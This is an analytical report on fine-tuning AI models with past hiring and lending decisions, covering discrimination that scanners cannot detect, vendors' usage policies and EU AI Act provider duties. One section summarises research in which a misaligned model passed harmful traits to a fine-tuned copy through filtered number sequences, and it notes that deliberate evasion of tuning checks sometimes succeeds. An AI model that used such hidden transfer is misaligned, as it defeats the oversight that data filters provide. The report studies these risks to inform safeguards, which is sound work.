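A scanner that looks for violence or hate would not flag any line in either file. An application followed by "reject" is an ordinary business record, and the 1,200 records that differ look the same as the rest. The discrimination is a difference between two averages, so a scan that judges one line at a time cannot detect it, however strict its threshold. A file would be more likely to fail if it included abusive comments from recruiters.

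The file may not include the applicant's age. An employer may have removed dates of birth to comply with the law or to be fair, and many never record race or disability. As the mortgage experiments showed, a model can still pick up on details that stand in for the missing ones, but a scanner has no labelled groups to compare.

Google Cloud advises customers that the labels in a tuning dataset should represent the correct answers or outcomes, and OpenAI lists historical data among the things that make good examples. An employer that uploads its recruiters' past decisions seems to be following both recommendations, even though nobody has established that those decisions were correct.

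Monitoring a model in use has the same weakness. Each exchange contains one application and one decision, so a classifier would have to compare thousands of them, along with the applicants' ages, to detect a pattern. AWS does look for recurring behaviour on its customised Nova models, but it uses scores from its harmful-content classifiers, and those scores would be low for all of these exchanges.

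Amazon's rules for its Nova models come closer than most to addressing discriminatory decisions. AWS's *Responsible use* lists bias against a demographic group among the kinds of content that its developers try to moderate. But that guideline covers what a model writes, and AWS tells customers whose workflows produce consequential decisions to assess the risks and arrange testing and human oversight themselves. Customers with an approved business reason can also adjust the moderation settings for fairness, one of four adjustable areas, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025).

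### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Some training data contains no pattern that a person would recognise, even after reading all of it. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

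Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that the researchers had made misaligned, the copy trained on them gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The transfer largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. The signal seems to lie in statistical patterns that only a closely related model picks up, rather than in words that a content filter could search for.

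This matters because customers don't always fine-tune on real records. OpenAI suggests training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and Microsoft has a tool that generates a dataset for customers who lack one. A vendor with too few real hiring decisions might have a model write some. If that model came from the same base as the one being tuned, it could pass on preferences that no scan of the text would reveal. The experiments involved favourite animals and general misalignment, so it is only a guess that a preference for younger applicants would spread this way. The more ordinary danger is that the generating model makes biased decisions and the new model copies them, as it would copy a recruiter's.

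All of this can happen without bad intent. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* both report that people who deliberately tried to get past these checks have also sometimes succeeded.

### What a check for discriminatory outcomes would require

A tuning service could look for discrimination in the uploaded file. It would first have to recognise that the records are hiring decisions, and then sort the applicants into groups and compare their success rates. A standard test divides the gap by its expected chance variation:

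z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' interview rates, p is the overall rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. A z above 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For the 20,000 records in the example, z is about 20. For a file of 100 records, which is enough to start tuning on Google's platform, the same interview rates give a z of 1.4, which is too low to rule out chance. Many small customers would have too few records to be checked this way.

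If the file doesn't record age or race, the service could infer them from graduation dates, names and addresses, but mistakes would hide part of any gap in interview rates. If it put a fifth of each group in the wrong one, the rates would appear to be 27.6% and 20.4%, a gap of 7.2 points instead of the true 12. The service would also need some measure of qualifications, because a gap in raw interview rates can have causes other than discrimination.

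Checking for gaps in outcomes between groups would intrude considerably on applicants' privacy. To protect applicants, the service would compile estimates of their race, age or health, and most of them have never heard of the service. Customers may object too, since their past decisions show how they choose staff, and a record of a gap could become evidence against them in court. Fine-tuning services currently compete partly by promising not to look at customers' data. Someone would also have to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and a cloud company is poorly placed to judge that for both a warehouse in Ohio and a bank in Frankfurt.

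Testing the tuned model with invented applications would avoid most of this. The service could run a standard set of CVs through every model tuned for hiring and report any difference in results between matched CVs to the customer, without needing any information about real applicants. But the test would have to imitate the customer's setup. Microsoft warns that a tuned model may not perform as expected unless it receives the same system message (the standing instructions sent with each request) that the customer used in training. The service could copy that message from the training file, run the test in the kind of private workspace Microsoft already uses, and keep only the result.

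A matched test is the more practical of the two, and there is little technical reason not to offer it as an option. The main danger is that customers would treat a pass as proof that the model doesn't discriminate, even though a model can pass and still reject older applicants more often in practice.

### Whether screening increases a model company's responsibility

A company that screens fine-tuned models may know more about a harmful one and have more power to stop it, and both can count against the company. If it measured a ratio of 0.60 between older and younger applicants and still released the model, it could hardly claim that a lawsuit was unexpected. Where a rule depends on actual knowledge, as one in Colorado's statute does, the test result could be the decisive evidence. Blocking some models also shows that the company can block others.

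A similar argument arose in American internet law. In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it carried but did not review. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened posts for offensive content. Prodigy's screening had left it worse off than CompuServe. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith. This protection probably would not extend to a company that tests a customer's hiring model.

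There is also a reasonable argument that checking reduces a model company's legal risk. Where liability depends on whether the company took reasonable care, a record of tests, thresholds and blocked models is good evidence that it did. Warning the customer shifts responsibility towards the customer, which can no longer claim it wasn't told. And ignorance is a weak defence where liability depends on what the company should have known, especially once competitors have shown that a test is cheap.

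The present checks probably do little to increase or reduce a model company's responsibility for discriminatory hiring. They do not show the company how a model treats older applicants compared with younger ones, and a pass on violence and self-harm is not evidence that the company took care to prevent age discrimination. The exception is a company that lets customers believe the checks cover more than they do. Under US tort law, a firm that takes on a protective task can be liable to third parties who are hurt because someone relied on it. An employer, for example, might skip its own testing because its model had "passed".

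A model company that tested fine-tuned models for discriminatory outcomes and blocked those that failed would be better protected from liability than it is now, while one that ignored the results would be much more exposed. If liability depends only on what companies actually knew, their safest choice is not to test. Lawmakers could correct this incentive by protecting companies that test in good faith and act on what they find, or by judging all companies on what a careful one would have discovered.

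### The checks in Cases A and B

If the employer in Case A downloads Llama 3.3 70B and tunes it on its own machines, no outside company scans the 20,000 records, checks the tuned model against a threshold before use, or can suspend it over a suspected violation. Meta would have no information about the employer, so the arguments from knowledge and from care would both have little basis. If the employer tunes the same model through Bedrock or Foundry, the cloud company may monitor its use, but the records would probably pass any checks and Meta would still receive no information about the employer.

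In Case B, messages about failed checks go to the vendor, because the vendor holds the account. The employer that buys the tool might hear only that the model passed a safety evaluation. It should ask which categories the evaluation covered, and whether anyone compared outcomes for older and younger applicants. The employer also depends on the vendor to answer the cloud company's questions. If the vendor ignored an AWS email about a suspected violation, AWS could suspend the vendor's access, and the employer's screening tool could stop working without warning.

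## Usage policies on high-stakes decisions

Automated checks on the text that passes through a model don't flag an ordinary rejection. Model companies also regulate hiring, credit and housing decisions through their usage policies, which set out what customers may do with their models. Most of the large companies now allow a model to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home if a person is involved, but they differ on how closely that person must review the decision.

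### What the companies allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include housing, employment and credit. The ban extends to any step that materially affects a person's important interests, so it would cover rejecting a candidate at the first screening as well as making the final choice.

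OpenAI is stricter with individual users. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern personal accounts outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, forbid using any output about a person to make credit, employment or housing decisions about them. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a personal ChatGPT account and acts on the answer breaks this rule even if she reads every CV. Her employer could do the same through OpenAI's API, as long as someone reviewed the result.

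Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, is the most detailed. It lists 11 high-risk areas and defines each one. Employment includes screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates. Credit includes approving or pricing a loan and producing a credit score for that purpose, and housing includes ranking rental applications. Before anyone acts on Claude's recommendation in these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. The customer must also tell the applicant that it used AI, though it needn't name the model. OpenAI's and Google's policies don't require customers to tell applicants about AI use.

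Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for hiring, lending or renting. A lender that let Claude approve loans automatically and sent only the refusals to staff would still break the policy. The same lender would probably comply with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which restricts only automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact" on individual rights. Favourable and detrimental decisions are hard to separate in hiring, because inviting some applicants to a limited number of interviews means turning others down.

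Google also asks for human "supervision", while OpenAI and Anthropic ask for review. A manager who watches a chart of weekly rejection rates is arguably supervising the decisions without reviewing any of them.

The other three companies are less specific. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services, as it stood in 2025, barred decisions with a consequential effect on someone's finances or job opportunities without appropriate human oversight. Amazon leaves testing and oversight to AWS customers. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 forbids unlawful discrimination in employment, credit and housing but doesn't require human review.

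| Company | Text | Rule on job, credit and housing decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terms for individuals, January 2026 | Outright ban on using output about a person |
| OpenAI | Usage policies, November 2026 | Allowed with human review |
| Anthropic | Usage policy, November 2026 | Allowed with review by a qualified person and disclosure to the applicant |
| Google | Prohibited use policy, December 2024 | Allowed with human supervision; no limit on decisions that do no harm to the person |
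| Microsoft | Code of conduct, 2025 version | Allowed with appropriate human oversight |
| Amazon | AWS guidance on responsible use | Allowed; the customer arranges testing and oversight |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 acceptable use policy, December 2024 | Silent on automation; bans unlawful discrimination |

Some open models come with even fewer conditions. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, which Microsoft lists for tuning, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for.

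Another OpenAI rule, which forbids classifying people by personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes, could interfere with testing for discrimination. Read literally, it would prevent an employer from using an OpenAI model to estimate its applicants' race, even if only to check whether its screening tool was fair.

### From bans to human review

Several of these companies used to ban automated high-stakes decisions outright. Anthropic once forbade automated decisions about whether people were employable or eligible for housing, including leases and home loans. By June 2024, its *Usage Policy* (2024) set requirements for high-risk uses instead, and it still does. An older version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions in employment, finance and housing and did not mention supervision.

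Google added the words about supervision in December 2024. Its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* said that the rewrite introduced no new policies. TechCrunch's *Google says customers can use its AI in 'high-risk' domains* (2024) reported that OpenAI still prohibited high-risk automated decisions entirely. By 29 October 2025, when its *Usage policies* (2025) took effect, OpenAI prohibited them only where no human reviewed them.

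Changes since then have mostly extended the conditions. OpenAI's 2025 version covered "decisions", and the 2026 version covers "actions", including transactions and submissions. The 2026 version also puts "such as" before its list of areas, so a customer can no longer argue that an unlisted area is exempt. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as a clarification.

According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes leave the duties the same and only make the list of areas more precise. Cornelißen (2026) reports the same position in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams. The requirements do seem to have changed for software vendors, though. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. A vendor selling a candidate-ranking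 tool to employers could have claimed that exclusion. The 2026 policy drops it and applies the requirements to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

### Tuned models and the person who reviews them

None of these three companies sets separate rules for decisions made by tuned models. A company's rules apply when the customer is using its service. OpenAI's rules cover all use of its services, and a model tuned on OpenAI's platform runs there. Anthropic's policy expressly covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, so it would apply to a copy of Claude 3 Haiku tuned on Bedrock. It also covers the end users of products built on Claude, so it can bind an employer that has never dealt with Anthropic.

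When a customer downloads open weights instead of using a hosted service, the developer can restrict what the customer does only through the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 also covers derived models. Anyone who offers a product containing such a model must display the words "Built with Llama", so the buyer of a screening tool would at least know where the base model came from.

The policies also restrict tuning data. Anthropic forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without its permission. OpenAI forbids training on its models' outputs if the new model is meant as a substitute for OpenAI's own. If a vendor lacked enough real records and wanted to tune a Llama model on fictional hiring decisions generated by Claude, it would need Anthropic's permission first.

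The customer always has to supply the reviewer. An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence if the law requires one for the work. Recruiters don't usually need a licence, so an experienced recruiter would qualify.

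Reviewing every rejection takes a lot of time. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, half from younger and half from older applicants, and uses the tuned model from the invented test, which advanced 30% of the younger group and 18% of the older. It would reject 7,600 people. At five minutes each, reviewing these rejections would take a recruiter about 633 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work. The review would use up most of the savings the employer hoped to get from the tool, which gives the employer a reason to make it a formality.

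Even a conscientious reviewer may not notice discrimination, because she, like the model, sees one application at a time. She is also likely to agree with the model if it learned from her own past decisions or those of colleagues who share her habits. Human review is better suited to catching individual mistakes, such as a misread qualification.

### Evidence of enforcement

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the 2025 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's usage policy. It finds that Anthropic could previously restrict a customer's access if it learned of a violation, but now needs only to suspect one and can warn the customer, limit the account or suspend it. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets customers appeal.

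The enforcement Anthropic described when it announced the new policy concerned influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page says that the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to find misuse, such as dangerous content, attacks on security, privacy violations and fraud. This is evidence that the companies enforce their policies, but there is little evidence here about whether they enforce the rules on hiring or lending.

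Those rules are also unusually hard to enforce from a distance, because a customer breaks them by not having a person review the decision. The model receives an application and returns "reject", and the exchange looks the same whether a recruiter then spends ten minutes on the file or nobody opens it. To find out, the model company would have to ask the customer how it handles applications, or hear from someone who knew.

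OpenAI's changelog shows that until October 2022 developers had to submit their applications for review and wait for approval, and that in November 2022 the company stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on monitoring instead. Since November 2026 it has required prior approval for platforms that give others direct access to its models, but products that only use a model for some of their features are exempt. A hiring tool would normally be exempt.

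Complaints from applicants are another possible source. Anthropic invites reports of biased output at a published email address, but an applicant who learns only that AI helped reject her doesn't know which developer, if any, to contact. OpenAI also grants some partners exceptions to its policies case by case, and she couldn't tell whether the employer had one.

If enforcement is this unlikely, the main legal effect of the policies may come from how others use them. Cornelißen points out that a customer's own clients or lawyers can now cite the express wording against the customer. A policy can also count against the company that wrote it, as it would under a European Commission proposal.

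### Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines

The EU AI Act strictly regulates AI systems that it classifies as "high-risk". Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and assessing a person's creditworthiness. It doesn't list private renting as such, but a tenant-screening tool that assesses whether applicants can pay may count as a creditworthiness tool. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The intended purpose is obvious for a tool called "CV Ranker", but not for an assistant that handles all kinds of office work.

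Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers the assistant. An authority would check everything the provider has published or agreed about the product, including its contracts and usage policy, to see whether it presents the system as broadly applicable and whether it consistently limits the system's use or excludes high-risk uses. If the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the whole system would be high-risk. This applies particularly where the system is capable of such uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

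Under the same paragraph, a provider can't rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote the excluded use. For example, a company's ban on using its assistant for recruitment would fail if its website carried a customer's story about shortlisting 5,000 candidates in an afternoon. The Commission wants any limits to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

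The European Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July, so the final wording may differ. Even a final version would not bind the courts, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies also have some time, because the EU has postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### How each type of policy would fare

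Only an outright ban has a good chance of keeping a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category, and only if it is consistent with everything else the company publishes. OpenAI's terms for individuals, for example, ban employment decisions altogether, but its usage policies, which also apply to individuals, ban them only when there is no human review. An authority reading both could conclude that OpenAI has not consistently excluded hiring.

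Requiring human review in a usage policy would probably not keep a system from being classified as high-risk. A company that lets customers rank job applicants if a recruiter checks the ranking has still allowed a high-risk use. Finn (2026) explains in *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft, that human involvement doesn't affect classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which it operates. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can hardly cite that oversight as a reason why its system isn't high-risk.

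Anthropic's policy explicitly allows customers to use Claude to screen, rank and reject candidates under certain conditions. That is more useful to customers than a vague policy, but it is also better evidence that Anthropic foresees and accepts these uses. Google's shorter policy has the same weakness, because it implies that supervised decisions about jobs and housing are acceptable.

Anthropic's exclusions don't match the EU's either. Anthropic doesn't require review when a customer uses Claude for internal summaries or analysis that isn't the final recommendation. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that the Commission would ask whether a hiring tool materially influences the decision, and would assess a combination of tools as a whole. Summaries can influence the decision, as the résumé-screening experiment showed. A customer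 could therefore comply with Anthropic's policy without anyone reviewing the summaries and still be operating part of a high-risk system.

Under paragraph 12, a provider that offers a broadly applicable system and says nothing about hiring has clearly not excluded that use. A ban on unlawful discrimination, such as Meta's, would not exclude it either, because the ban implies that customers may use the model for employment decisions as long as they do so lawfully.

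### Whether almost everything becomes high-risk

DLA Piper objects that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. In its view, the user of a general-purpose tool decides what to do with it, and so sets the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. It thinks the draft largely confirms this view, but the presumption complicates it. Many companies advertise their assistants for human resources, recruitment or legal research, and they may not be able to undo that with a clause in their terms. The argument predates the Act. In a white paper to the EU, OpenAI (2023) had already named the requirements for general-purpose systems and the scope of some high-risk uses as its main concerns.

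The Act gives the objection some support. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take over the provider's role, but only if the system wasn't already classified as high-risk. If nearly every such system were high-risk from the start, this rule would rarely apply. The draft is also somewhat inconsistent. In paragraph 10 the Commission separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but in paragraph 12 it counts foreseeable uses as intended ones. Perhaps it means that a use can be misuse only if the provider has ruled it out.

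The simplest answer to the objection is that providers write their own policies and advertisements, so one that doesn't want the duties of a high-risk provider can prohibit use in hiring and stop promoting its product for that purpose. It would lose some customers, but it seems fair to ask a company that wants those customers to accept some of the duties that come with them. This argument is less persuasive for a small provider that has never promoted its product to recruiters and merely failed to list everything that customers shouldn't do.

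Paragraph 12 also concerns systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. ChatGPT, with its interface and tools, is a system. The weights of Llama 3.3, which Meta publishes for others to build on, are a model, and releasing them doesn't by itself make Meta the provider of a high-risk system. An API falls between the two, and companies that sell API access to models would benefit most from a clearer final text.

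Some systems covered by Annex III are not classed as high-risk, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents. This exception excludes systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants is unlikely to qualify.

If the final guidelines keep paragraph 12, model companies will have a reason to return to the outright bans they have been abandoning. Such a ban would also reduce how much a model company must help customers comply with the Act. Usage policies can carry legal weight in the United States too, for instance under Colorado's exemption for certain chatbots. But a written ban alone wouldn't stop employers from tuning models on their hiring records, and it could leave them without the documentation they need to do it safely.

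### The policies in Cases A and B

In Case A, the employer's recruiters read only the applications that the model lets through, so nobody reviews the rejections. If the employer had tuned Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, this would break Anthropic's policy, and so would failing to tell applicants about the AI. With a tuned Gemini model, the lack of review would probably break Google's policy. If the employer ran Llama 3.3 70B on its own machines, the lack of review would break no Meta rule, though Meta's ban on unlawful discrimination would still apply. The choice of base model does not affect whether the tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The employer built it to screen applicants, and that purpose is clear without relying on paragraph 12.

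The vendor in Case B sells a product for screening applicants, so its tool is also high-risk, and a clause requiring employers to review each result wouldn't change that. If the vendor had built the tool on Claude, Anthropic's conditions would bind both the vendor and the employer that bought it. Only the employer can give a recruiter the authority to overrule the tool and deal directly with applicants, so the vendor would need to pass both conditions on in its contract. It would also need to design the product so that recruiters can see and reverse rejections, because they can't carry out the required review if the tool shows them only the successful candidates.

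## When the EU AI Act makes the customer the responsible provider

A company that tunes a general model on its hiring records and uses it to screen applicants will usually become the provider under the EU AI Act, the role with the heaviest duties. This is because the company has given the model a purpose on the Act's list of high-risk uses, not because it tuned the model, so it would usually be in the same position if it had only written a prompt.

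### Hiring and credit

The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so these rules don't apply to a use that isn't on it, however much that use affects people. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

The European Commission interprets this point broadly in its draft guidelines. A tool only has to noticeably influence the choice, for example by moving some applicants up a shortlist, even if it doesn't make the final choice. In one example, which resembles Cases A and B, software compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and gives recruiters a ranking, such as the top five candidates. The system is high-risk even though the recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are the main input to their decisions.

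A tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs isn't high-risk, because the employer doesn't control it. The Commission would exempt software that only turns the tasks and qualifications a recruiter supplies into a job description, but would treat it as high-risk if it chose the qualifications itself.

Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or produce a credit score. This includes systems used for mortgages and ordinary consumer loans, but not those used for premium credit cards or holiday loans, those that assess only companies, or those that mainly detect financial fraud. A lender that uses one fine-tuned model for both mortgages and holiday loans has a high-risk system.

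A system that only sets the price of a loan isn't covered either, even if it uses a credit score from elsewhere. A lender's interest rates could therefore show racial gaps like those in the mortgage experiments without the Act classifying the pricing system as high-risk. But the lender might not avoid that classification by splitting one process into a scoring tool and a pricing tool, because the Commission also wants authorities to assess connected tools as a single system.

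### Private renting

Point 5(a) covers decisions about social housing only when a public authority, or a body acting on its behalf, makes them. Private landlords' decisions are covered, if at all, as assessments of creditworthiness. The Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for a service or repay credit, and says a score used to decide who gets access to housing is high-risk.

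The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a credit agency that produces scores and passes them to third parties, which use them to decide on housing applications. The agency's system is high-risk even though someone else makes the decision. A landlord who only buys the score doesn't appear to be the deployer, so the Act probably gives that landlord no duties.

A tenant-screening model that predicts whether applicants will pay their rent is therefore probably high-risk. A model tuned on a landlord's past decisions is harder to classify, because those decisions partly reflect whether applicants seemed able to pay, but also whether the landlord wanted children or pets in the building, or liked the way someone wrote. If a vendor sells the model as a way to find reliable tenants, an authority could reasonably conclude that reliability includes paying the rent. A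 tool that only sorts enquiries by how promising they sound could fall outside Annex III, even though it might learn a landlord's reactions to dialect. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, and private tenant selection would be a sensible addition.

### The exceptions, and why profiling rules them out

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, or does preparatory work for an assessment. It also exempts a system that detects patterns in past decisions, as long as the system doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.

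In recruitment, the Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews, confirms a lawyer's bar membership or enters CV information into a searchable database. It wants authorities to interpret the conditions for exemption narrowly. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

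None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances or reliability. A tuned model that reads an application and answers "interview" or "reject" predicts how suitable the applicant is, and a credit score predicts whether someone will pay. It is hard to see how a model tuned on past hiring or lending decisions could make new ones without profiling.

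The exceptions are more useful for audits. The Commission would exempt a system that analyses anonymised interview notes, scores and hiring outcomes to look for bias in past decisions. It would not exempt a system that also evaluates the recruiters who made those decisions, because evaluating recruiters is profiling too. An employer that uses AI to check its records before fine-tuning should therefore compare groups of applicants and avoid rating individual recruiters.

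Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must write down their reasons before they sell or use the system, and they must register the system in an EU database. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), this year's amendments kept the registration duty but reduced the information providers must supply. An authority that disagrees with the provider can order it to comply with the full rules and fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid them.

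### The three triggers in Article 25

A company that didn't create a high-risk system can still become its provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out the three ways in which this can happen:

- **Point (a):** the company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. The companies can agree by contract to allocate the duties differently.
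- **Point (b):** the company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- **Point (c):** the company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Fine-tuning a general assistant for hiring normally doesn't fall under point (b) of Article 25, because that point applies only to a system that is already high-risk, and a general assistant normally isn't. Separate EU rules cover general-purpose models, and under those rules a customer whose tuning uses a very large amount of computing can become the provider of the model itself. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) discusses both sets of rules and lists substantial modifications of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models as a single item. A reader could easily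 conclude from this that tuning a general model for hiring is a substantial modification under Article 25.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company is the provider of a high-risk system under point (c), even though it hasn't trained anything, because it has changed what the system is for.

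| What the customer does | Do the weights change? | Does the customer become provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| Tunes a general assistant to sort invoices | Yes | No |
| Writes a prompt that makes the assistant rank CVs | No | Yes, point (c) |
| Tunes the assistant on hiring decisions and screens applicants with it | Yes | Yes, point (c) |
| Sells a vendor's screening tool under its own brand | No | Yes, point (a), unless a contract allocates the duties differently |
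| Retrains a vendor's screening tool on its own records | Yes | Only if this is a substantial modification, point (b) |

The second and third rows assume that the assistant wasn't high-risk to begin with. If paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines made it high-risk, the customer would become the provider only under point (a) or (b). A customer that tuned the assistant on its hiring decisions would probably still become the provider, since the assistant's original provider is unlikely to have assessed that change in advance. A customer that only wrote a prompt might remain a deployer. The Commission's broad reading could leave more responsibility with the company that sells the assistant.

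### Building a new system from a model

Article 25 concerns existing systems, and downloaded weights aren't a system. If an employer downloads the weights of Llama 3.3, fine-tunes them, and connects them to its applicant database with a prompt and a screen for recruiters, it has built the first system itself, so it is the provider under the Act's basic definition in Article 3(3).

An employer can become a provider without selling anything because, as Schnurr notes, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. An employer might argue that it hasn't put an unbranded internal tool into service "under its own name", as the definition requires. But that would exempt almost every system that a company builds for itself, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's express mention of own use.

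An API falls between a model and a system, but whether it counts as one or the other rarely changes who the provider of a hiring tool is, because the customer using the API becomes the provider either way. The classification does affect how much help the customer can demand from the model company.

### When staff use a general assistant

Schnurr also describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. The human resources staff still rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. He thinks it is unclear whether the company has become a provider, and worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

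CERRE received support or input for this series from companies including Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot. The worry is still fair, because a company whose recruiter pastes two CVs into Copilot cannot document how Copilot works.

The Commission's draft guidelines would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must still review the relevant information in the reports. By analogy, a tool that summarises a CV the recruiter also reads is probably exempt. A tool that compares candidates is closer to evaluating them, and the Commission counts both scores and qualitative judgements as evaluation.

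It should also matter whether the company or an individual employee chose the use. If managers give every recruiter a prompt template for comparing candidates, that is good evidence that the company has changed the assistant's purpose. One recruiter's experiment is much weaker evidence. A company that doesn't want to become the provider can forbid staff to compare or rank candidates with the assistant, though the rule won't help much if managers know that everyone ignores it.

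Point (c) is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent with access to a company's email and files might start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr considers point (c) poorly suited to cases where the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour.

### Retraining a tool that is already high-risk

Point (b) matters most to companies that buy a screening tool and then adapt it. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. A conformity assessment checks that a system meets those requirements before it goes on the market or into use.

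In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor didn't anticipate these changes in its assessment, they are likely to be substantial, which would make the retailer the provider.

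It is less clear whether smaller changes make the retailer the provider. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, including jobs the vendor never assessed. It might also lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings screen, a change the vendor could hardly claim it didn't foresee. If the vendor replaces the general model inside the tool with a newer one, it remains the provider because it made the change, but it may need to repeat the assessment.

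Routine retraining is the variant closest to fine-tuning. Suppose the retailer retrains the tool every year on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but results for different groups may shift. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the initial assessment.

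Suppose the vendor's assessment allows yearly retraining as long as older applicants advance at no less than 0.85 times the rate of younger ones. If the retailer retrains the tool and the ratio moves from 0.90 to 0.88, the change is within what the vendor assessed. If the ratio falls to 0.60, the change is outside the assessment and the retailer has probably become the provider. The retailer may not know this unless it calculates the ratio. Retraining can also reinforce the tool's earlier choices, because the latest records include people the tool rejected.

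Vendors can therefore influence who becomes the provider by deciding which changes to the tool the first assessment covers. If it covers a wide range, customers can retrain the tool while the vendor keeps the provider's duties. A narrower assessment is cheaper for the vendor, but a customer that retrains the tool may take over those duties without realising it. Before buying a tool, an employer should ask which changes the assessment covers.

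Many small updates can add up to a large one. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office could require periodic checks for this, though he acknowledges that they would add to the compliance burden. When a modified product needs a new assessment, EU guidance on product rules lets the manufacturer reuse its tests for anything that the modification didn't affect.

### What providers and deployers must do

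A company that becomes a provider has to meet the requirements for the system and set up an organisation that can keep meeting them. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* lists requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, along with a quality management system and a conformity assessment. For hiring and credit systems, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body.

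| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check training and test data for bias and take steps to correct it | Keep the input data it controls relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand and override it | Give the task to trained people with the authority to intervene |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
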